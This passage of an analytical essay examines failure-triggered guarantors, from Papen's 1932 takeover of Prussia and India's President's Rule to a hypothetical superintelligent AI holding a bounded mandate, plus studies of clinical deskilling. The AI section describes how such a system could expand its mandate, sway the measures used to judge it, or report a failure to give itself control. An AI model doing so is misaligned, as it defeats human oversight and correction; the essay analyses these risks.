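The decree relied on two powers in Article 48 of the German constitution. One allowed the president to compel a state to carry out duties to the Reich that it had neglected, but the judges found no proof that Prussia had neglected any. The other allowed the president to take any necessary measures when public order was seriously disturbed or endangered, and the judges held that this condition was met. The Reich's commissioners could therefore run Prussia's ministries and police. But the Reich could not take away the Braun government's right to represent Prussia in the Prussian parliament or in the Reichsrat, the council where the states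 voted on national laws.

The court sided with Prussia on the question of blame but left it without control of its police. Messer considers the powers left to Braun mostly ceremonial, and the court warned that the president could remove the ministers completely if they exceeded those powers. By the time of the ruling, Papen's appointees had been running the administration for three months. On 6 February 1933, a week after Hitler became chancellor, a new decree took away the ministers' remaining powers.

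The court had a humane reason to set blame aside, since people in Altona needed protection whoever had started the fighting. But if disorder alone can trigger intervention, a guarantor can benefit from disorder it helped create. The judges could have upheld emergency policing without also letting the Reich replace Prussia's ministers.

### What Papen intended

There is strong evidence that Papen chose the date before Altona and then used the riot as justification. Messer lists three aims Papen had: to replace a paralyzed cabinet with one that could contain the violence, to keep the Nazis from taking power in Prussia, and to reunite the Prussian and national governments as Bismarck had done. The Spectator also thought that Papen had forestalled Hitler, and preferred Papen's control of the Prussian police to Hitler's.

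It is much less certain that Papen lifted the SA ban in order to cause riots. Jungle World, a left-wing German weekly, describes his policy as a calculated state crisis. But he also had a separate motive for lifting the ban, because he wanted the Nazis to tolerate his government. His predecessor, Heinrich Brüning, had also considered appointing a commissioner for Prussia before the summer's violence. Papen may have accepted the risk of bloodshed to get a deal with the Nazis and then found the bloodshed useful.

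The Reich's public justification for the takeover was weak. It claimed that the Prussian police could not or would not act against the radical left, and The Spectator observed that the Reich could hardly have accused Braun and Severing of being soft on the Nazis. The killing continued after Papen took control. Twelve people died on election day, eleven days later, though new police chiefs might have needed longer to have an effect.

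Messer's account shows that the Reich could have withheld help from the Prussian police, though it gives no example of the Reich doing so. In 1930, when a Nazi interior minister in Thuringia began to reshape the state's police to suit his party, the Reich stopped paying its share of their costs. The Reich had a good reason, but a guarantor could use the same power to weaken a police force and later cite the weakness as grounds to take over.

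### How India's central government takes over a state

Article 356 of India's constitution lets the central government take over a state without the soldiers and riot that Papen needed. The state's governor, whom the central government appoints, can report that the state's government has broken down, but this report is optional. The prime minister and cabinet decide whether the state has failed, because the President issues the proclamation on their advice. Parliament must also vote to approve it. Under the resulting President's Rule, the central government takes over the state's executive and Parliament takes over its lawmaking.

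Each time both houses of Parliament approve a proclamation, it can stay in force for up to six months, as Sagar explains in *Emergency Powers* (2016). Central rule can continue past a year only if there is a national emergency and the Election Commission certifies that holding a state election would be difficult. A party with a majority in both houses can therefore appoint the governor whose report is the main evidence of failure, decide whether to impose central rule, and win the vote that approves it.

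B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of the constitution, hoped that the article would remain a "dead letter". When another member asked whether it would allow the centre to step in to ensure good government, Ambedkar replied that the quality of a state's government was not for the centre to judge. Sagar believes that the drafters wanted to hold a power in reserve against parties, especially the communists, that might win a state election and then dismantle democracy.

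The centre used it against an elected communist government in Kerala in 1959. The governor reported a mass upsurge and a failure of law and order, although the government had a majority. Sharma (2024), in *Modi's Nehru Jacket*, concedes that some of that government's measures were controversial but argues that all were within its powers. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru at first opposed removing the government, but his daughter Indira Gandhi, then president of the Congress party, supported it. The Kerala High Court later refused to review the proclamation, holding that Parliament should judge whether it was proper.

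### Counts, and the mass dismissals of 1977 and 1980

Sharma counts 121 proclamations between 1950 and 2024. The table's figure for the third period is that total minus the figures for the other periods.

| Period | Proclamations | Per year, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1962 (Nehru) | 8 | 0.6 |
| 1963–1989 | 72 | 2.7 |
| 1990–early 2014 | 33 | 1.4 |
| 2014–2024 (Narendra Modi) | 8 | 0.8 |

One of the last eight, in Andhra Pradesh, began in March 2014, before Modi took office. The low figure for Nehru's years is weak evidence of restraint, because his Congress party governed nearly every state and had few rival governments to remove. Sharma finds that almost all of those governments faced central rule at some point.

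The clearest examples of a government declaring a failure that had not occurred came after India's national elections. In 1977 the Janata Party defeated Indira Gandhi's Congress nationally, while Congress still governed many states. In a letter of 18 April, the home minister cited the national result as evidence that voters' views had changed. Rajasthan argued in court that this did not threaten law and order and was not a constitutional ground for dissolving its assembly, according to CaseMine's copy of the judgment. The Supreme Court did not stop the Janata government, which dismissed nine Congress state governments on 30 April. On 17 February 1980, after returning to power, Indira Gandhi dismissed nine state governments run by her opponents.

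In both years the centre treated state governments as having failed because their party had lost a separate election. The letter did not need to misreport conditions in the states, because the constitution did not define breakdown narrowly enough to exclude this argument.

The Sarkaria Commission, which the government set up in 1983 to examine relations between the centre and the states, reviewed the record. In a chapter called *Emergency Provisions*, it sorted past cases into four groups:

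- those in which the dismissed ministry still had a majority
- those in which nobody else got a chance to form a government
- those in which the old ministry could have stayed on as a caretaker but did not
- those in which central rule was inevitable

Its chapter dealt separately with the 1977 and 1980 cases, under a heading about wholesale use for a political purpose. The classification is useful because three of the groups can be checked without guessing at motives. For example, one can find out whether a ministry had a majority and whether the governor asked the opposition to try to form a government.

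According to a minister's answer in Rajya Sabha's *Recommendation of NCRWC on article 356* (2002), a later constitutional commission found that central rule had been warranted, and even inevitable, in a fairly large number of cases. If no party can form a government and an election is months away, someone else has to run the state.

The record also suggests that insecure national governments abuse the power, not only dominant parties. In *Fact-Check on the Use and Abuse of President's Rule in India*, Dubey sorted 113 cases up to 2016 and found that short-lived, insecure governments were the most inclined to misuse it. The Janata government used Article 356 as often in three years as Indira Gandhi had in her first eleven. A government that expects to fall soon may worry less about precedents that its opponents will later use, which lowers F in the guarantor's condition. Dubey's "controversial"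 category is broad, though, and includes cases in which the Sarkaria Commission objected only to the procedure.

### Removing a majority before declaring it lost

The centre can try to cause a state government's failure by taking away its majority. Persuading a dozen legislators to defect is far easier than starting a riot, and each of them may have private reasons to do so.

Sharma describes the method in Andhra in 1954, where Congress governed in coalition with two smaller parties. Congress pressed the chief minister and other ministers from one of these parties to join it. Some did, members of the other party left the government, and the coalition collapsed. The central government then imposed President's Rule, citing instability, without exploring whether another coalition could govern. In Orissa in 1961, Congress's national leaders demanded that a coalition partner merge with their party.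 The chief minister could not arrange the merger, the coalition broke up, and central rule again followed.

Sometimes the centre avoided a count of support in the assembly. In 1953 it took over PEPSU, a northern state governed by a non-Congress coalition, ten days before the assembly was due to meet. A tribunal had just annulled the election of the chief minister and eight other members, but the coalition claimed it still had a majority under a new leader, and the governor was willing to let it continue. The communist leader A. K. Gopalan summed up the pattern by saying a state could have a Congress ministry or no ministry.

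Sharma's evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. The haste in PEPSU is documented. The pressure on Andhra's ministers is too, but merging with a coalition partner is ordinary politics, and a party can want a merger without wanting central rule. Orissa's chief minister did blame his own party's methods for the crisis.

### The Bommai judgment

The case that changed the law began in Karnataka in April 1989, when twenty legislators from the governing party wrote to the governor that they had no confidence in the chief minister, S. R. Bommai. The governor reported this to the President on 19 April, according to the Supreme Court of India's summary. The next day, seven of the twenty wrote again to say that they supported Bommai. Bommai offered to prove his majority in the assembly, but the governor reported that Bommai had lost his majority, and the central government took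 over the state.

The Supreme Court ruled on Karnataka and five other states in March 1994. It held that judges could examine the material on which the President had relied, and that the centre could not dissolve a state's assembly until both houses of Parliament had approved the proclamation. It also held that when a ministry's majority was in doubt, it should be tested by a vote in the assembly, not by the governor. Parliament had barred courts from reviewing proclamations through a 1975 amendment to the Constitution of India, but a later Parliament removed the bar in 1978, which made this ruling possible.

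The assembly vote matters most for preventing gaming. A governor can misjudge or misreport a majority, but a public count settles the question in an afternoon. Keeping the assembly undissolved also leaves something to restore if the centre loses in court. Both rules came too late for Bommai, whose state had held a new election years before the judges found his removal unconstitutional. After a mob destroyed the Babri mosque in Ayodhya in 1992, the centre removed three other state governments, all run by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), and the court upheld those removals.

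However, the Bommai judgment leaves a gap, because a vote in the assembly shows whether a chief minister has lost the majority but not why. If the party in power nationally has won over enough legislators, the chief minister will lose an honest count. Since the judgment made it less useful to falsely claim that a majority was lost, a central government that wants control of a state now has more reason to bring about a real loss.

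### Did the court cause the decline?

Proclamations fell steeply after 1994. Sagar gives the court some credit but attributes much of the fall to weak central governments in an era of coalitions. Between 1989 and 2014, prime ministers usually depended on regional parties that also governed states. Dismissing one regional party's government could frighten the others whose votes kept the cabinet in office.

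The timing doesn't settle the question, because coalition politics returned five years before the judgment and Dubey finds that misuse had already declined considerably after 1980. The judgment also failed to restrain at least one later government. In May 2005 the centre dissolved Bihar's newly elected assembly before it had met, claiming that politicians were trying to assemble a majority by illegal means. In *Rameshwar Prasad v Union of India* (2006), the Supreme Court of India noted that the case was unprecedented and found the dissolution unconstitutional. Dubey doubts that a stable government would have emerged even without the dissolution.

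The period after Modi's victory in 2014 is a better test, because a single party again had a national majority while the Bommai judgment still applied. If coalitions had been the only restraint, the central government would probably have used Article 356 about as often as in the 1970s, but it used it less than once a year. This suggests that the court had some lasting effect. The evidence is weak, though, because Modi's party also governed many of the states and had other ways to put pressure on the rest.

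### Nehru and Modi compared

Sharma argues that Nehru and Modi had a similar purpose, which their similar totals don't reveal, and that judges have been retreating from Bommai. The early cases under Modi are mixed evidence for this. In Arunachal Pradesh, Congress had 47 of the 60 seats before 14 of its members defected to the BJP. The speaker disqualified the defectors, leaving Congress with 33 seats, still a majority. The centre imposed President's Rule in January 2016 without a vote in the assembly, and the governor later denied having recommended it. The Supreme Court restored the Congress government. Sharma describes this as the first time the court had in effect reinstated an elected state government.

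In Uttarakhand two months later, the speaker disqualified nine defectors and the centre took over the day before a confidence vote. The state's High Court restored the chief minister, Harish Rawat, but the Supreme Court suspended that order within a day. The Supreme Court then ordered a vote in the assembly, which Rawat won, and he returned to office. Sharma sees the suspension as the point at which the court began to abandon its own restraints, but given the outcome, Bommai seems to have worked, though slowly.

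The case of Jammu and Kashmir supports Sharma better. The BJP left the state's governing coalition in 2018. Its former partner claimed enough support to form a new government, but the governor dissolved the assembly without a vote, and President's Rule began that December. The constitution protected the state's special autonomy by requiring local consent to any change. In August 2019 the centre replaced the body that was supposed to consent with the state's legislature, whose powers Parliament was exercising under President's Rule. Parliament then consented on the state's behalf to ending the autonomy, and split the state into two centrally governed territories.

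A guarantor that may make permanent changes has more to gain from taking control, so a larger penalty is needed to deter it. India's Supreme Court declined to decide whether the takeover of Jammu and Kashmir was valid, and held that measures taken during President's Rule were not invalid merely because they were irreversible. The German court of 1932 had tried to limit what the national government gained from taking over Prussia, by letting Braun's ministers keep the state's votes in the Reichsrat.

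Other scholars place less weight on Article 356. Tarunabh Khaitan describes Modi's centralisation as subtle, indirect and incremental, in contrast to Indira Gandhi's open attacks on the states. Chanchal Kumar Sharma and Wilfried Swenden argue that a dominant party encroaches on the states only when its leadership is centralised and safeguards are weak. On that measure they find Modi closer to Indira Gandhi than to Nehru, whose dominance left the states more room. Neither account portrays Modi's government as respectful of the states, but both are consistent with the view that Bommai made dismissal harder and the centre turned to other methods. Sharma, who criticises Khaitan, partly accepts this view, since he attributes the modest number of proclamations to restraints left over from the coalition years.

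His strongest statistic was that in the decade to 2024 the centre imposed President's Rule only on states that its opponents governed, while ignoring crises in states run by the BJP or its allies. Jammu and Kashmir already did not fit this pattern well, because the BJP had been part of the government there. His main example of an ignored crisis was Manipur, where the centre imposed President's Rule the following year.

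### Manipur

The breakdown in Manipur, a small state on the border with Myanmar, was real. Fighting between the Meitei and Kuki-Zo communities broke out on 3 May 2023, killing at least 260 people and displacing nearly 60,000, according to Pratidin Time's *President's Rule Revoked in Manipur Effective Immediately After BJP Names New CM* (2026) and other reports. The BJP governed both the state and the country. Kuki-Zo leaders accused the chief minister, N. Biren Singh, of complicity in the violence, and opposition parties called for him to leave office.

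Singh stayed for 21 months. He resigned on 9 February 2025, after legislators from his own party renewed their calls for his removal (Goreja, 2026, *President's Rule lifted in Manipur*). The centre imposed President's Rule on 13 February, and the governor's report cited a breakdown of constitutional machinery. According to National Herald, a newspaper linked to the opposition Congress party, this happened because the BJP could not agree on a successor (*Manipur gets new chief minister year after Biren Singh's exit*, 2026). The centre suspended the assembly rather than dissolving it, so the BJP's majority there survived.

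A guarantor would be likely to delay in this way when its own party already governs the state, because the centre then gains little by taking over and has little reason to declare even a real failure. If that is what happened, the centre gamed the guarantee by refusing to admit that the trigger had been met, and people in Manipur suffered as a result.

The centre had a respectable case for not dismissing Singh's government, which had a majority. Ambedkar had insisted that the centre should not remove a state's government for governing badly, and critics who object to dismissals in Kerala on vague grounds of disorder cannot easily demand one in Manipur. But the constitution also obliges the centre to protect states from internal disturbance, which it can do without dismissing a government, and a party's national leaders can ask their own chief minister to resign. The case against dismissal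 therefore does not explain why 21 months passed before Singh left office.

Central rule seems to have helped for a time. Officials reported fewer gunfights, more than 1,000 arrests and over 3,000 recovered weapons. On 4 February 2026 the centre revoked President's Rule, and another BJP politician, Yumnam Khemchand Singh, became chief minister, with deputies from the Kuki and Naga communities. This fits badly with the opposite interpretation of the delay, that the centre was waiting for a pretext to seize control. The New Indian Express' *Khemchand Singh takes oath as Manipur Chief Minister after President's rule revoked* reported that some Kuki-Zo organisations had told their legislators to stay out of the new government.

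The violence returned within months. In April an explosion killed two sleeping children, and Nagas and Kukis began fighting each other, which The Sangai Express' *Trouble makers with an agenda Hands in the conflict situation* (2026) describes as a new battlefront. In October, after three more killings, protesters in Imphal East district burned effigies of Khemchand Singh and other leaders and demanded that they resign for failing to improve law and order, according to Vanglaini's *Manipur* (2026). The central government again had to decide whether a state government led by its own party had failed.

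## A superintelligent AI as guarantor

If a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any person or human institution, acted as guarantor, the people it protects might be unable to evaluate its claims. By contrast, anyone can follow the count when an Indian state assembly votes on whether a chief minister still has a majority.

Scholars have written very little about this possibility. The most direct treatment is Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a work of political theory that offers arguments and historical comparisons but no data. Rost notes that no established literature addresses a limited governing role for such a system. There is some evidence on the related question of whether people keep their skills when a capable system is ready to step in, but the best of it comes from hospitals.

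### What the AI would be allowed to do

Rost calls the arrangement bounded superintelligent authority. The AI would have a constitutional mandate in one specified domain, such as monitoring risks to human survival or checking compliance with treaties. National, regional and local institutions would keep full authority over everything else. People could constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the AI's role through constitutional procedures, and they would have to renew the arrangement regularly.

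Rost does not propose building such a system or claim that anyone could. He assumes the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate, so the problems he describes do not depend on the AI being hostile.

An AI with a standing job such as monitoring would not strictly be a failure-triggered guarantor. But Rost requires its powers to rest on "demonstrated incapacity" at lower levels of government and to be proportionate to it, which makes incapacity the trigger.

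### If every local government counts as failing

The principle of subsidiarity supports giving the AI problems that lower institutions cannot handle. Rost argues that a superintelligent AI would, by definition, outperform those institutions at almost everything, so it would trivially meet the test of demonstrated incapacity across an ever wider range of problems.

The trigger would then place no limit on intervention, and nobody would need to fake a failure. A government that wanted to hand over an expensive service could truthfully report that the AI would run it better. Anyone who wanted the AI to have more power could say the same without having to point to a riot or a missing quorum.

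However, doing a job worse than an AI is different from being unable to do it. A town whose engineers supply clean water is able to do so, even if an AI would do it more cheaply. Rost infers inability from worse performance without defending the step. His conclusion follows if the AI's own performance sets the standard, but not if the constitution sets a fixed standard of adequacy.

Suppose a district's ambulance service officially fails if it reaches fewer than 90 per cent of emergencies within 15 minutes.

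| District's service reaches | AI's service would reach | Failing compared with the AI? | Failing against the fixed standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| 93% | 99% | Yes | No |
| 97% | 99% | Yes | No |

Under the comparative test, improving from 93 to 97 per cent does not protect the district from losing its powers, because no performance it could achieve would be good enough. The fear of losing them therefore gives it no reason to improve.

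Under the fixed standard, if the district has 10,000 emergencies a year and reaches 93 per cent of them in time, about 600 people wait longer than they would under the AI. Rost, drawing on Follesdal, answers that communities may legitimately prefer to govern themselves even when a higher authority would get better results, because taking part in decisions has value of its own. This argument is easier to accept for town planning than for ambulances. The AI could reduce these delays by advising the district's dispatchers without taking charge of them, though they might come to depend on the advice.

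A fixed standard also makes gaming worthwhile again. A district at 93 per cent that wants the AI to pay for its ambulances could let the service slip below the standard, to 89. A fixed standard is still better than a trigger that is always on, because a district that wants to keep its service can do so by running it adequately.

### How a limited mandate could grow

Rost describes three ways in which the AI's powers could expand, and each could wear down a fixed standard too.

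Legislatures might hand over more powers voluntarily. If an AI forecasts floods well, a legislature may let it operate the reservoirs, and later let it decide where people can build. Each decision would be democratic, but together they would leave local government with little to do. Voters who saw a neighbouring district reach 99 per cent of its emergencies might also press to raise the 90 per cent standard until it was close to what the AI could achieve. Rost's remedy is a constitution that makes such transfers difficult, but people could fairly complain that it sometimes stopped them from getting what they had voted for.

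A crisis could also lead the AI to exceed its mandate. In a pandemic or a financial collapse, people would want it to act, and would probably approve afterwards if it succeeded. Rost recommends deciding in advance what it may do in an emergency. Such rules matter more if the guarantor might let a crisis develop, as some human guarantors have, but Rost's argument applies even to a real emergency that the AI handles well.

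The third route is unclear boundaries. An AI in charge of the electricity grid could reasonably point out that hospitals, water pumps and data centres all affect its work. The better it gets at finding such connections, the more of government it can describe as part of its job. Rost wants an independent body to decide where the mandate ends.

### Who could enforce the limits

Rost thinks better institutions could ease the problem of a growing mandate, through independent review and limits that courts can enforce. He is less hopeful about whether people could accept as legitimate decisions they cannot understand, or be free under a power they cannot effectively contest. He argues that these questions need new political theory.

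His own account of oversight makes the hope about limits look optimistic. He compares the AI with a central bank. Legislators with their own economists can see whether the bank is meeting its inflation target, question its leaders and eventually replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. With a superintelligent AI, they would weaken together, because they all depend on overseers who can judge the AI's performance for themselves. The AI might be the only one able to estimate what would have happened without it, and it could influence the measures people use to judge it.

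Rost acknowledges part of the difficulty, which is that the limits would have to hold against an AI that could demonstrate the benefits of exceeding them. He says this leads back to the problem of making a powerful system accept correction, which he regards as unsolved. Better institutions could therefore contain the mandate only if engineers solved that problem first.

How much overseers need to understand also depends on how the limit is written. A judge can tell whether the AI gave orders to the police or stayed in office after its term ended. If the mandate allows whatever is necessary to prevent a war, the judge has to decide what was necessary, and may have only the AI's explanation to go on. The fixed standard for ambulances is comparatively easy to enforce, because auditors have to assess the ambulances, not the AI's reasoning. But people would have to collect the response times themselves,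 because otherwise the AI could give itself control by reporting a failure.

Review must also be binding. Rost's example is the European Union's "yellow card", which lets national parliaments object that a draft law breaches subsidiarity. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a draft on the right to collective action, the first time enough had objected to force a review. The European Commission could have kept the draft despite the objections. It withdrew the draft, but said it did so because member governments did not support it.

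Even a binding decision to end the AI's role would require people who could take the work back. If the district had no trained crews left, voting against renewal would mean accepting a period without a working ambulance service.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Researchers have tested for loss of skill among doctors who use AI to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancer.

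*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. Once introduced, it switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

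Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients when working without it. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. On days with AI the rate was 25.3 per cent, also below the original level, but that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

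The study was observational, and something else may have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if some of those rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

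A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a less established measure than adenomas.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
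|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's detection rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI was introduced. But the trial could have missed a modest loss, because the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points and some inexperienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons.

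The two main studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors were more like officials whose guarantor is still available, and the Norwegians were more like officials whose guarantor has left.

There is little evidence of any loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study. None of this research tests the case that matters most for a long guarantee, in which a generation of officials never learns to do the work without AI. The experienced doctors had all learned their trade before the AI arrived, so they already had the skill to work without it.

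### Institutions that stop training people

An institution can lose capacity by not replacing staff who leave, even if none of its staff gets worse at the job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls one version of this anticipatory disinvestment. When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to spend money or years on learning it. Fewer people then have the skill, which makes the move to AI more necessary.

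Kulveit and colleagues make the argument about the economy, but it also applies to a government that expects a superintelligent guarantor. A health ministry might close its training programme for ambulance crews five years before the AI was due. If the AI arrived late, a district would have neither the crews nor the AI. The expectation could also create the failure that the test is meant to detect, because a district that once ran an adequate service might no longer be able to by the time anyone applied the test.

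This is a theoretical argument, and nobody has measured how large the effect would be. Training might also continue for other reasons, for example because professions insist on it. But studies of working doctors would miss the loss the argument describes, because the people affected never enter the profession.

### Paying to keep a skill that is rarely needed

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models this choice for a firm, such as a radiology practice, that sells work done mostly by AI. The firm's reports look equally good whether or not its staff could catch the AI's mistakes. A firm with skilled staff can show that they could catch them by pledging to pay damages for any they miss, because it expects to pay less often than a firm without such staff. An insurer may cover part of the pledge.

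In Bauer's illustrative scenario, the AI fails on a quarter of jobs. Skilled staff catch about 84 per cent of those failures and unskilled staff about 17 per cent, and clients can prove 60 per cent of the failures that staff miss. A skilled firm that pledges 100 on each job can therefore expect to pay about 2.4 per job. If the firm insures half the pledge, half of all firms are skilled, and the insurer adds a quarter to expected claims for its own costs and profit, Bauer's formulas give these figures.

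| Arrangement | Skilled firm's average cost per job |
|---|---|
| No insurance | 2.4 |
| Half insured, no audit, same rate for the whole profession | 5.8 |
| Half insured, full audit of each firm's skill | 2.7 |

Insurance makes the skilled firm's pledge more expensive because the firm pays the insurer's markup and, under a uniform rate, also pays for the mistakes of unskilled firms. Both costs reduce the profit from having skilled staff, so fewer firms will find it worthwhile to keep them in practice. An audit lets the insurer charge each firm for its own expected mistakes. In this example, that removes about nine-tenths of the added cost and leaves the markup.

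In the model, the insurer has no reason of its own to audit, because it earns money by overcharging skilled firms and an audit would cost money and end that income. A guarantor that gained power from local weakness would have a similar reason not to find out which districts could still manage alone.

The figures are scenario values, not estimates, and Bauer says no study has measured how practice affects the share of AI errors people catch. The comparison with a guarantee is also loose, because a district usually pays no premium, but the effect of a uniform rate carries over. A guarantor that gives every district the same help on the same terms, whether or not its crews still train, gives none of them a reason to keep training.

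Bauer adds that an auditor using the same AI models as the firm may have the same blind spots. A district could test its ambulance crews by switching the AI off for a week and counting how many emergencies they reached. It would be harder to test whether officials could still recognise a mistake by a superintelligent AI, because someone would first have to know that it was a mistake.

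## Whether gaming weakens the duty to step in

Suppose an inspector finds that a district gamed the trigger by closing its ambulance service so that the guarantor would have to run one. People in the district will continue to have heart attacks, and most of them had no part in the decision. The guarantor still has to decide whether to send ambulances.

Refusing to help a population could be justified if it had forfeited its claim to help through its own conduct, or if the claims of others outweighed its own, as when a lifeboat crew leaves one swimmer in order to save five. A minister who lies about the state of the courts may forfeit any right to ask for favours, but the victims of a massacre have not lied to anyone. Anyone who argues for refusing them help therefore has to show either that they share the blame or that helping them would place too great a burden on other people.

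If a government is only pretending that it can't do its job, the guarantor can reasonably press it to do so before sending anyone, as long as the people in danger can wait. But once neglect or sabotage has caused a real collapse, there may be no one left in government to press.

### The argument for refusal

The argument that helping costs other people too much has four premises:

1. If the guarantor rescues people after a gamed failure, more leaders will game the guarantee.
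2. If it refuses, leaders will expect it to refuse again and will game the guarantee less.
3. The failures this prevents would kill more people than the refusals do.
4. The guarantor should do whatever leaves the fewest people dead, whoever they are.

Whether rescue encourages more failures depends on the case. The evidence that it does is fairly good for Kosovo but weak for a general rule about rebellion. A guarantor that refuses one rescue to deter gaming will also find it hard to convince leaders that it would refuse again, because if it cares about the population, it will be tempted to help next time (the Samaritan's dilemma). Leaders elsewhere would also have to know why it refused. If they thought it had run short of troops, they would conclude that the guarantee was unreliable, and so would honest governments.

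To compare the deaths, suppose each failure kills 10,000 people without help and 2,000 with it, and a guarantor that always helps can expect eight gamed failures in a decade. A guarantor that wants a reputation for refusing has to refuse every time.

| Policy | Gamed failures in the decade | Deaths in each | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 8 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Always refuse, and half the failures still happen | 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
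| Always refuse, and a quarter still happen | 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Always refuse, and an eighth still happen | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Because a rescue saves 80 per cent of lives, refusal saves lives overall only if it prevents more than 80 per cent of the failures. The better the guarantor is at rescuing people, the weaker the argument for refusal. If help usually came so late that it saved only 20 per cent, refusal would have to prevent just over 20 per cent of the failures. Kuperman thinks most humanitarian interventions do come too late, so this is a serious possibility.

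Even if refusing to intervene would save more lives overall, it means letting people die because of what strangers might do later. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms accept a similar risk to hostages. But they may still send soldiers to free the hostages, because ransom money, unlike a rescue, encourages kidnappers. Likewise, a leader who fakes or causes a failure wants a specific reward, such as cash, foreign troops or a rival's removal. Withholding that reward deters the next leader. Letting the population suffer adds little deterrence if leaders do not care about that suffering.

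### Harms that come about through other people's choices

Rescuing one population can hurt the next only through a later leader's decision, such as neglecting a levee or provoking a massacre. The philosopher Ned Dobos calls such harms mediated consequences. His "International Rescue and Mediated Consequences" (*Ethics & International Affairs* 26.3, Fall 2012) examines whether they can make a rescue wrong. Most writers assume they can. On their view, the requirement of proportionality, that force should not do more harm than good, covers every foreseeable harm, including rebellions by other groups that hope for rescue.

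Dobos starts with rebels whose own government is about to murder or enslave them. They could overthrow it quickly and with few deaths, but a frightened dictator in another country would respond by killing so many of his own citizens that the revolt would do more harm than good. Dobos thinks the rebels would still be justified in defending themselves, not merely excused, but acknowledges that this is an intuition. If it is right, foreigners who could achieve the same result with the same harm should be equally free to act, unless something about their position makes a difference.

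One possible difference between interveners and rebels is how predictable the bad reactions to their actions are. A court held a decorator liable for a burglary after he left a client's house unlocked. Another court did not hold a London council liable when its broken water main forced a tenant out and squatters then wrecked the empty house, because squatters were unlikely in that neighbourhood. Interveners might similarly bear more responsibility than rebels if interventions were exploited much more often than revolts. Dobos finds no evidence that they are, and points out that revolts also spread, as they did in the Arab Spring.

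Rebels also have special duties to their own people, which may allow them to give their people's lives extra weight, whereas an outside state normally owes the same to all foreigners. Dobos accepts this argument for some interventions but not all. For example, a state that armed the dictator now killing his people may owe those people more than it owes others. A guarantor's promise of protection seems to create a special duty too. However, if the guarantor has made the same promise to ten other communities, it has the same duty to them, and later victims of gaming are likely to live in those communities.

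A final objection is that rebels who hold back may die, while foreigners can stay at home. Dobos answers with the case of a man whose attacker will murder dozens of bystanders if the man resists. If the man may defend himself anyway, he may also ask a bodyguard or a passer-by to defend him, although neither is in danger. A state could act for an oppressed group in the same way.

A police officer is a harder case. Officers must protect all law-abiding citizens equally, so it may be wrong for an officer to save the man if dozens of other people would die as a result. Dobos recognises the difficulty and replies that police officers chose their role, while states in general have not. But a guarantor that has promised to protect many communities has taken on a very similar role. Dobos's argument is therefore more convincing for a state that volunteers to help than for a guarantor.

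At most, the argument shows that a guarantor may carry out a rescue, not that it must. Dobos also sets aside harms to the people the rescue is meant to help. So if paying a ruler encourages him to starve the same province again, the second famine could still be a reason not to pay.

### Rawls's duty of assistance and its cut-off

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the political philosopher John Rawls argues that well-ordered societies have a duty to assist "burdened societies", which lack the political traditions, the skills and often the resources to become well-ordered themselves. A well-ordered society is either liberal or what Rawls calls decent, meaning that it is not liberal but respects basic human rights and consults its members. The aim of assistance is to enable a burdened society to manage its own affairs, and the duty ends once it can, even if the society is still relatively poor.

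Rawls says that the duty of assistance is "in no way diminished" for badly governed societies, even though he thinks that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and that almost any society could become well-ordered with the resources it has. He cites Amartya Sen's study of four famines, including those in Bengal in 1943 and Bangladesh in 1974, which found that food production had not fallen far enough to cause famine under a decent government. Bad government changes what kind of help will work, because money alone will not correct it.

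Choice matters more in Rawls's example of two societies, both already liberal or decent, that start with the same wealth and population. One industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers a leisurely, pastoral life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be unacceptable to tax the first society to benefit the second, and he uses the example to argue against principles of global equality that set no point at which transfers stop.

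The pastoral society can still govern itself and has only given up some extra wealth, so the example does not support abandoning a town that neglected its levees and is now under water. Rawls's reasoning would let a guarantor refuse to top up the society's income, but not ignore a famine there. A government just above the cut-off might regain a claim to help by letting its institutions decay. *Global justice without end?* (2005) keeps a cut-off but sets it higher, requiring a society to respect the right to an adequate standard of living and not only to subsistence. That would protect more people, but it would also tempt better-off governments to let their institutions decay.

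### People who did not choose

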